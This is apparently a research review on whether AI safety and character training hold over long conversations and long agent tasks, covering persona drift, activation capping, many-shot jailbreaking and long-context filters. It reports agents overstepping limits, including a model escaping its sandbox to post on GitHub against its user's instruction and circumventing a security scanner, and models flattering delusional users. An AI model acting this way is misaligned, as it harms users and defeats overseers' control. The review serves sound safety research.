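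Peart and colleagues tested the models in June and July 2026, after OpenAI's second update. They used the API, the interface for programmers, with no system prompt, reasoning or memory, so their results don't measure ChatGPT with its safety notes. The difference could be large. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that models behaved very differently through the API and in the chat interface, and Anthropic's self-harm tests showed how much a system prompt can help.

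In Liao and colleagues' test, which did use the public chat interfaces, GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in nearly every conversation, and 16.7% of its conversations contained repeated harm. But those simulated users were in an open crisis, which is easier to recognise than a few passing remarks. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases in a benchmark from the company mpathic, which is based on 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long.

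A chatbot that first responds well may do worse after the user objects. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. Without a special prompt about teenage users, the chatbots failed to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse 10 to 12 percentage points more often when the teenager pushed back against an answer.

The smaller gap for the Claude models might come from differences in the principles that developers write for their chatbots. Peart and colleagues note that Anthropic's guidelines call for Claude to volunteer information a user would want and to protect the user's interests, whereas OpenAI's guidelines put more weight on what the user has requested. Their data can't show whether these differences caused the smaller gap, and both Claude models still responded more weakly when the signs were spread out.

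## Does training a stable character prevent drift?

Developers often describe how a chatbot should behave in a written document and train the model to act on it. This is character training, which aims to give a model stable values and manners instead of a list of refusals. Suppose a widower has talked to a chatbot every evening for a month. He now writes that it is the only friend he needs and that he has stopped answering his brother's calls. He hasn't asked for anything forbidden, so practice at refusing is of little use. A model trained to care whether people have others to rely on might reply:

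> I'm glad these evenings have helped. I don't want them to take your brother's place, though. He knew her too, and he can sit in the room with you. Could you ring him back tomorrow, even for five minutes?

Developers hope a model that has learned its character and the reasons for its behavior can respond well late in a conversation, even when the situation is unlike anything in its training.

On a rival view, the character is only a role, and the conversation can replace it with another. Pre-training teaches a model to continue the words of countless kinds of speaker, and later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the usual choice. A simple formula expresses the idea:

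P(r | c) = Σ_z P(z | c) × P(r | z, c).

Here c is the context, r is the reply and z is a character who might be speaking. The formula is a simplification and doesn't describe what the network computes. But it shows how a conversation could change the model's behaviour by making another character more probable, even if the assistant character stays the same.

Suppose the assistant is 1,000 times as likely as a flattering confidant at the start, and each message from a lonely user makes the confidant 25% more likely relative to the assistant. The two become equally likely after about 31 messages. If character training makes the assistant 10,000 times as likely at the start, they become equally likely after about 41 messages, only ten later. To prevent drift and not just delay it, training would also have to reduce how much each message shifts the odds toward the confidant.

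Research on characters set by a prompt gives some support to the hope that training a stable character prevents drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that models gradually stop following the rules a user has set and return to their default way of replying. If so, developers should make the character they want the default. In *Point of Order* (2025), a study of simulated civic debates, fine-tuned characters deteriorated less between early and late turns than characters created by a prompt alone. Some fine-tuned characters became easier to identify as the debate went on. However, the training examples all included earlier dialogue, so late turns resembled them more than the opening did. Like a trained refusal, a trained character may be most stable in contexts similar to those it was trained in.

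### Writing a character into a model

AI companies say little about how they train character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of character training. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on 11 characters. These included sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic and malicious characters, a "loving" one that offered gentle support, and a "flourishing" one that told hard truths and put the good of humanity first.

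The researchers first wrote a constitution for each character, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's constitution, for example, describes an assistant that teases people gently and jokes about its own imperfections. A statement for the widower's chatbot might be "I want the people I talk with to have others they can turn to."

In the next stage, distillation, a larger model received the constitution as a system prompt and answered requests in character. The small model answered the same requests without the constitution. Direct preference optimisation then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. Afterwards the small model could act in character without any instructions in its context. This removes one possible cause of drift, because the character no longer depends on a system prompt that could lose influence as the conversation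 grows.

Ten statements leave out much of a character, so in the last stage, called introspection, the small model wrote more training data about its own character. It answered ten prompts, such as a request for a long biography of itself, 1,000 times each, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on all 12,000 transcripts.

To measure the effect, they repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits, drawn from a set of about 150, without revealing its choice. A judge then worked out which one it had picked. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character, so models from different companies ended up with similar preferences. Models also became less likely to choose traits that clashed with their constitution, even though the constitutions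 described only the desired behaviour. For instance, models trained on the loving and flourishing characters both chose arrogance less often. This gives some support to the hopeful view, since a model that generalises from ten statements to traits they don't mention might also generalise to unfamiliar situations.

### Pressure to abandon the character

Maiya and colleagues also tested whether the models would drop their characters when told to. They took 500 ordinary prompts and added one of eight instructions to stop role-playing and answer naturally. They then used a classifier to predict which of the 11 characters had written each reply. If the model had gone back to sounding like a standard assistant, the classifier would usually fail.

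The researchers compared character training with system prompts and activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's hidden states while it runs. Characters set by a system prompt often collapsed. Steered characters held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Character training did best on average across the three models, and the version with introspection did better than distillation alone. A judge also found the trained models' replies more coherent than the steered ones, which could become wildly exaggerated.

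Only one test covered more than a single reply. The original model, which had no character training, answered a request. The user then wrote "Tell me more," and a trained model wrote the second reply. In this very short prefilled conversation, the bland first answer makes the trained model more likely to continue in the same style. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the intended character in the second reply, where 1 is perfect.

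| Model | Distillation only | With introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Introspection clearly helped the models return to character after an out-of-character reply, but it isn't clear why. The extra data included 2,000 ten-turn conversations, so the models may have benefited from practice over several turns or from more training. A version trained on 12,000 ordinary conversations in the same character would help separate these explanations.

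Neither test measures safety, because the classifier recognises a manner of writing and the scores are averages over all 11 characters. A sycophantic model that keeps flattering the user counts as a success, and so does a malicious one that keeps giving harmful advice. When the researchers asked several versions of Llama where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, poetic and caring versions all declined, each in its own style. The experiments show that training can make a character hard to change, which is useful only if the character is good. They also stop at the second turn, so they don't show what would happen after a month of conversations.

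### Measuring distance from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked the assistant character through longer conversations by looking inside the network. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which was among the most capable models at the time.

They first had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each one, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The researchers discarded replies in which the model hadn't taken on the role and averaged the hidden states from the rest. They did the same for replies the model gave as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

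v = average state as the assistant − average state across the other roles.

A reply's position on the axis is how far its hidden state extends in the direction v. A high value means the network's activity resembles its activity when it acts as the ordinary assistant.

When the researchers analysed how the roles differed from one another, the largest difference ran in a similar direction to the axis, with reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The axis was therefore not just a product of how they had defined it. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to accept an assigned role completely. Qwen, for example, began to claim a birthplace and years of work experience.

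Gemma's base model, which had no assistant training, had almost the same main differences between roles as the trained model. Steering base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants. These results support the view that the assistant is a role built from characters in ordinary text. Further training could still tie the model more firmly to that role, so the role isn't necessarily fragile.

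Lu and colleagues simulated conversations by having other models play the user in four settings: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each setting, they invented five users with twenty topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated this with three different models as the user, and people checked that the transcripts read naturally.

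In conversations about coding and writing, the models moved only slightly and stayed within the normal range for the assistant, but in therapy and philosophy conversations they moved much further away. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, even though no user was trying to break the rules. Replies far from the assistant end tended to follow emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience. Practical questions and requests for a specific piece of work kept the model close to that end.

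Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message and much less on where the model was before. This suggests that the falling curves reflect something other than gradual erosion. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. In one example, a user had gotten Qwen to play a criminal, but a series of ordinary practical questions brought it back to the assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated attempts, after consistently complying with earlier ones.

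In the example with the confidant, every message added to the effect of the ones before. If the latest message matters most, the widower's chatbot may be at risk because he has become more open over the month, rather than because the conversation is long. Developers could then make progress by training on difficult messages, even in short conversations. But the analysis can't settle this, because what users write depends on everything that came before, and the researchers didn't compare the same message early and late in a conversation.

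### From distance to harm

A model that has moved away from the assistant character may still be safe. To test how this drift relates to harmful answers, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the harmful requests. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers.

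The character that replaces the assistant also affects how harmful the answers are. The model was about equally far from the assistant when it played an angel as when it played a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Distance from the assistant is therefore better understood as a loss of protection against harmful answers than as a measure of how harmful they will be.

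This experiment used two-turn conversations in which a system prompt assigned the role, so it doesn't show that a model that drifts during a therapy-like conversation becomes more willing to help with a crime or worse at supporting the user. The evidence for harm in such conversations comes from a few individual examples. In one, Qwen assured a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness that they weren't losing touch with reality, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. In both cases, the model's position on the axis had fallen during the conversation.

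### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues then stopped the models from moving too far. Their method, activation capping, changes the hidden state h at several layers of the network according to

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the method adds 2v, which moves it back up to 5.

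The researchers tested the method on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful role. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded against the three original models 65% to 89% of the time, so the same reduction would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of them succeeding. The researchers chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on the same kinds of test, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

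The researchers replayed their example long conversations with movement along the axis limited. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the distressed user's messages as a sign of serious trouble. Because the researchers changed the movement directly, this is good evidence that it contributed to the original replies. But the user's messages were fixed, so they didn't respond to the models' new replies, and a handful of examples is too few to tell how often the limit helps.

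Activation capping corrects the hidden states each time the model runs instead of training the weights, so the original behaviour returns when someone turns it off. The results show what a more firmly anchored character might achieve, but not that training can produce one. Lu and colleagues list steering during training as a possible next step. A simple test of character training would be to measure whether a trained model moves less along the axis in the same therapy-like conversations. Neither Lu's team nor Maiya's ran this test.

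### Where conversations settle

Some models may have a stable character of their own that becomes clearer as they talk. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. An attractor state is a pattern of behaviour that conversations settle into, whatever their subject. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies at first resembled those of other models but gradually moved towards that model's typical style. The same happened when the researchers gave neither copy a side to argue.

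They then paired different models and measured how far each moved from its own usual endpoint towards its partner's. A score of 0 means the model didn't move in that direction, and 1 means it moved the whole way. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.27, and it pulled several partners towards its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano scored highest, at 0.67. However, the published table pairs GPT-4.1 nano only with GPT-4o mini, a model from the same company, while Claude Haiku appears with five partners.

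Models seem to differ in how easily a partner can change them, which is encouraging for training more stable ones. But Ko and Geiping don't compare training methods, so their results don't show that character training caused Claude's resistance. They also measured style and opinions, not safety, and a model could be hard to influence because it is confidently wrong.

A model can also drift towards an attractor that its developer never intended. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 ended in what the company called "spiritual bliss". The copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with few words. The model drifted a long way within each conversation, so consistent behaviour across conversations doesn't guarantee a stable character within them. A human user would probably have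 changed the subject, so this result shows more about the model's tendencies than about everyday use.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3, before Claude Opus 4, hoping that traits such as thoughtfulness would make the model more discerning about when and why to decline a harmful task. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Anthropic expects that explaining its reasons will instil good values more effectively during training, but acknowledges that Claude's replies may not always live up to the document.

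Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons help in *Teaching Claude Why*. They fine-tuned copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data, then measured how often each copy chose the harmful option in fictional dilemmas. In these dilemmas, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

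| Additional training data | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

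Examples of good behaviour helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the test, but adding the reasons for the behaviour helped a lot. The results were similar when several of the datasets had exactly 8,000 transcripts each, so the difference wasn't due to the number of examples.

In the advice data, a user faced an ethical problem and the model only gave advice, yet training on these conversations changed what the model did when it had to act for itself. The effect depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the trained model made harmful choices 19% of the time. The advice-trained model also did better in a broader safety assessment than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test.

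In other experiments, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters before teaching it to chat. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories show an AI setting healthy boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, which is close to the widower's situation. The benefits survived a later stage of reinforcement learning, whereas recovery training for single replies was easy to undo. But that stage used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it was more likely to reinforce the character than to weaken it.

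These experiments are the best evidence that understanding reasons helps a model in unfamiliar situations. The situations were unfamiliar because the kind of task was new, but none of the dilemmas tested whether a model that gives sound advice at the first turn still does so at the fiftieth.

Two findings fit the rival view better. Claude Sonnet 4 made harmful choices more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, as if its good behaviour were tied partly to the role of Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character.

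Anthropic has used these methods in its released models since Opus 4.5, and some later models, including Fable 5.1, still had problems in long conversations. Those models might have done worse without the methods, so the problems don't show that the methods failed. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on reasons for good behaviour and another on an equal amount of good behaviour without the reasons, then compare their replies turn by turn in long emotional conversations.

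### When warmth makes a model less accurate

A stable, well-meant character can still cause harm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, argued that friendliness reduces accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content, then fine-tuned five models on the result. They asked the original and warm models questions about facts, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

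The final version of the study, published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), reports that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. (The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which must refer to particular models or conditions, since the averages for the four sets of questions range from 4.9 to 8.6.)

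Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warmth is therefore the most likely cause, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as before, and most did as well on tests of general ability, so a developer who checked only these things would have missed the problem.

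The users who seem most affected are also the ones who draw models away from the assistant character. When someone writes about their sadness, the model moves along the axis, and if it has been trained for warmth, its answers also become less accurate. If emotional messages become more common during a conversation, errors could rise even if length itself has no effect. But Ibrahim and colleagues put each question in a single message, so their study shows a higher error rate but not how that rate changes from turn to turn.

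The results from *Open Character Training* suggest that the problem may depend on the model. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with the flourishing one, although the flourishing constitution calls for candour. This drop is too large to put down to chance, though Maiya and colleagues describe the characters' effects on ability as minimal. Llama lost 0.5 points with the loving character and 3.0 with the flourishing one, while Gemma gained slightly with both.

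In human conversation, warmth often goes together with avoiding disagreement, and a model may learn both at once. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate. They suggest rewarding accuracy and warmth together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Anthropic's experience with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also points to a tension between warmth and pushback, but doesn't show that the tension is unavoidable.

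Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training can also make models easier to manipulate into harmful replies. This need not contradict the unchanged refusal rates, because a model may refuse a direct request and still comply with a clever one. Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages in the training data to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, and they report that this helped in tests on four models. With such data, a model can learn to stay kind without simply agreeing. The widower isn't hostile, so training for his case would need examples in which the user is affectionate and the kind reply is to disagree.

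## Does safety training hold in very long contexts and long-running tasks?

Most of the experiments so far stopped within about twenty turns, and many used contexts of only a few thousand tokens. Commercial models accept far more. The smallest limit among the four models tested in *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) was 128,000 tokens, and Grok 4 Fast accepted two million, roughly the length of fifteen novels.

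### Three kinds of length

People use "long context" to describe situations that test different things. For example, the treasurer of a small charity might exchange two hundred messages with a chatbot about her worries over the accounts. She might also give it 300 pages of contracts and ask one question about them. Or she might connect it to the charity's email and bank account, tell it to pay nothing without her approval, and leave it to work through six months of invoices.

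In the conversation, much of the context consists of the model's own replies, so a bad habit in earlier replies can become stronger in later ones. With the contracts, other people wrote almost all of the text and the model hasn't replied yet, so it has no habit to continue. It must still find the passages that matter and use them to judge the request. In the invoice task, the context fills up with tool results and a record of the model's own actions. Nobody reads each step, a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse, and the software may delete or summarise older text to make room.

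Benchmarks measure length in different units. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one benchmark whose tasks average 20 rounds of interaction and another whose tasks take more than 400 tool calls and 200,000 tokens. A single document can also reach 200,000 tokens in one turn, so *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measures the number of steps separately from the amount of text. It also distinguishes between a model missing a fact in a long document and a model losing its own earlier reasoning because software removed it. Training a model to search documents won't recover the removed reasoning.

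A model can also find an instruction and still not follow it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) calls the ability to retrieve and use information from a long context necessary but not sufficient for keeping to a constraint. The treasurer's assistant might break her rule about payments and still state it correctly an hour later.

Alignment training has included little long-context data. According to *LongPO* (2025), only about 0.1% of the data used to align Meta's Llama 3.1 models had long contexts, because developers wanted to preserve performance on short ones. That figure is for alignment in general, not just safety, and companies may use more long-context data now.

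### Safety data with long documents

In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built what they describe as the first safety training set for long contexts. Its 17,000 examples average 40,900 tokens, or roughly a hundred pages. Some combine a harmless text with a misleading question, some hide harmful passages in a longer text, and some use texts that are harmful throughout. Each ends with a safe reply for the model to imitate.

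The researchers trained six small models on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and tested them with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about long texts. The answer a model chose usually showed whether it had misunderstood the task, missed the relevant information, noticed the danger but answered unsafely, or answered safely.

For two of the models, they also mixed the safety data with an equal amount of ordinary long-context training data and compared several kinds of safety data. The table shows how often each model chose the safe answer.

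| Safety data, mixed with ordinary long-context data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| An existing set of short safety examples | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| LongSafety's questions and replies without the long texts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Full LongSafety | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data and ordinary long-context data can't replace long safety data, but their results support a weaker claim. Both models kept almost two-thirds of their improvement when the long texts were removed, so suitable questions and replies mattered more than length. The long texts added another four or five points. Both models gained, but a difference of that size on 1,000 questions is modest evidence. The ordinary long-context data had no consistent effect. Without it, LongSafety brought Llama to only 50.6% but Qwen to 66.5%.

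The gains also appeared when the length limit exceeded the length of the training inputs. Across the six models, training raised the average score by 7.7 points at limits of both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. However, the test texts averaged only 41,900 tokens, and the researchers cut longer texts to fit the 32,000-token limit. If the other settings only raised this limit, at most a third of the texts could have reached 128,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about inputs of that length.

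Training on long texts also helped with short requests. On a set of harmful requests strengthened with attack techniques, scores rose by 19 to 36 points, while scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Huang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, but scores on ordinary long-document tasks also rose, so the models hadn't simply stopped answering.

Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that choosing a safe answer is easier than writing one. All six models improved more on kinds of task missing from the training data than on those in it. They may have generalised well, or they may have learned to prefer whichever option sounded most cautious. An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *LongSafety* (2025), pairs 1,543 long texts with requests that people wrote to expose safety problems. Testing the models on it could show whether the gains carry over to another team's material.

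In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models on inputs of 64,000 tokens. The models still refused about 95% of plainly stated harmful requests, but far fewer when they had to infer the harm from information scattered through the input. Safety training seems to carry over best to long documents when the request looks like those in the training data.

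Results change again when the model acts as an agent. Hadeliya and colleagues gave agents harmful and harmless tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, such as random text or fiction. With random padding, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5's rate was high and steady.

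The rise in GPT-4.1 nano's refusals may reflect confusion rather than caution, since its performance on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range. Much of the padding was also unlike anything an agent would normally read. The experiment still shows that a model's refusals can rise or fall even when the request stays the same.

A separate safety filter may not catch what the model misses in a long context. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 filters trained almost entirely on short texts. As inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe content the filters detected fell by more than half on average. Detection fell because unsafe text made up a smaller proportion of the input, not because of the total length, and checking the input in smaller pieces improved detection.

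### When bad examples accumulate

A context can also become long because it contains one example after another of an assistant behaving badly. In-context learning then pulls the model towards the same behaviour. Researchers describe the effect with

log L(n) = a + b log n,

where n is the number of examples and L(n) measures how improbable the model finds a harmful reply. The level is a, and the slope is b. A negative slope means that every doubling of the examples lowers L by the same percentage, so the harmful reply becomes more likely.

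In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised the level but left the slope unchanged, so models withstood more examples but still failed eventually. This would be a problem for any model with a large context window. Ackerman and Panickssery found a more hopeful result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. In some, the context contained 8 to 65 cases of an assistant answering harmful questions or insulting the user, but the assistant behaved properly in the final reply. These are much like recovery examples, with many bad replies in the context instead of one bad opening. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples.

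They also tested a protection that needs no training: the operator removes the chat template's special markers from users' messages, so that pasted text can't pass as the model's own replies. The table shows how often one automatic judge rated the final reply appropriate when the context held the largest number of bad examples tested, usually 48.

| Test set | Original model | Fine-tuning | Marker removal | Both |
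|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 100% | 27% | 99% |

Fine-tuning alone restored good behaviour in all four sets. Adding marker removal made little difference to the replies, although it made harmful replies slightly less probable in three sets. Marker removal alone worked well for harmful questions but poorly for insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because this small model struggled to follow examples without the usual markers, so a stronger model might benefit less.

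After fine-tuning, the slope was also no longer negative in three of the four sets, so more examples didn't make the harmful reply more likely. In the fourth set it was still negative, at −0.011, and the researchers used that figure to estimate that the fine-tuned model might start to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They couldn't check this because Llama's context window in their experiment held only 8,192 tokens.

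A model could resist bad examples by ignoring all examples, which would make it much less useful. To test for this, the researchers showed both models up to 64 labeled strings of ones and zeros, without instructions. The fine-tuned model learned the rule as well as the original did. It also refused fewer harmless requests than the original. The main drawback appeared in long, harmless conversations, where judges preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 22% of the time. Both models' replies were appropriate, but the fine-tuned model explained less and had partly lost its usual style. More varied conversations in the training data might fix that.

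This is the most direct evidence yet that fine-tuning can make failures rise less steeply as the context grows, instead of just lowering the overall failure rate. But the context grew by adding unrelated examples, not through the turns of a developing conversation like Allan Brooks's.

Training also requires access to the model's weights. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) instead proposes a single fixed safe example, which developers can use without changing the model.

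### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how its staff used a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Its user had told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the project's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the software that isolated it from the internet, found one and published its results on GitHub, a step on which earlier models had given up.

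OpenAI paused access, made changes, and then restored access to a limited group. It trained the model to better remember instructions during long tasks, after finding that its models did this less well in long tasks than in shorter ones. It states that the resulting model "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (a rollout is one complete run of a task). It also turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

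Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI gives no figures for either. It doesn't describe the training data, say how much longer the model stayed within its limits, or compare the model with a version that lacked the new training. Tests based on real incidents match the length and circumstances of actual work. But if developers also train on them, a model may score well and still make other mistakes.

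Better memory would also solve only part of the problem. In another incident, the model worked around a security scanner that had blocked it and stated in its reasoning that it was doing so, which shows it hadn't forgotten the restriction. The GitHub case is less clear, because the model had two conflicting instructions and may have remembered both. To prevent failures like these, training would have to teach the model to stop when a restriction keeps it from reaching its goal, even after hours of work.

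OpenAI tested its new monitoring system, which reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity but doesn't say how many there were. A monitor can catch more bad actions even if the model attempts as many as before, so this result isn't evidence that the training worked. OpenAI also hadn't seen any serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but that reflects training, monitoring and limited use together.

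OpenAI makes similar claims for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It acknowledges that earlier models sometimes treated a new message during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or earlier constraints, and it says Astra handles such messages better. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, in OpenAI's evaluations, Astra was also more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. These results come from the model's developer, and OpenAI (2026) revised some of its alignment evaluations less than three weeks after the launch.

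### Keeping to a user's limits

Independent experiments show more clearly when agents break the limits users set. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, built 103 tasks with harmless users. In one, the user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After some unrelated conversation, the user asks it to resume. The researchers varied the length of the history and whether the user repeated the limit. The table shows how often each model finished the task but broke the limit.

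| Model | Short, repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, repeated | Long, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

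For GPT-5.5, neither a long history nor leaving the limit unrepeated raised the failure rate by itself, but together they raised it twelvefold. The model was clearly able and disposed to follow the limit, but it often didn't apply it when the limit appeared only in old messages. The long histories contained just over 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns, so a full context window can't explain the failures.

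Shen and colleagues prove that if the risk at each dangerous step never falls below some fixed minimum, however small, an agent that continues indefinitely will almost certainly break the limit. It has a chance of never doing so only if its risk keeps shrinking fast enough. If the risks at successive steps were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, that chance would be 50%. Training is unlikely to produce such a pattern, which is a good reason to also have something outside the model that can block an action.

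Their two-part remedy doesn't train the agent. A language model records limits when the user states them and adds them back when a related task comes up. A rule-based checker then blocks actions that would break them. With both, GPT-5.5 had no violations in the tests, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%.

Over a long task, models may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave agents formatting rules during a long debugging task. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required reference number. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this pattern. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules, so the decline isn't inevitable. Across the wider set of models,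 failures rose with the number of tokens but hardly at all with the number of turns, which is another reason to measure tokens and turns separately.

Gamage attributes the decline to fading attention. In-context learning could also explain why only the bans faded. Every reply with the reference number is an example of including it, but a reply without bullet points doesn't show that they are banned. All the rules concerned style and wording, so it is unknown whether bans on dangerous actions fade in the same way.

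When a task outgrows the space available, many agents replace older text with a summary, a step known as compaction, which can remove a rule the agent was given. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. The models never broke the rule while it was visible, but broke it 30% of the time after compaction. There were no violations when the summary kept the rule, so the violations came from losing the rule rather than from the models' unwillingness to obey it.

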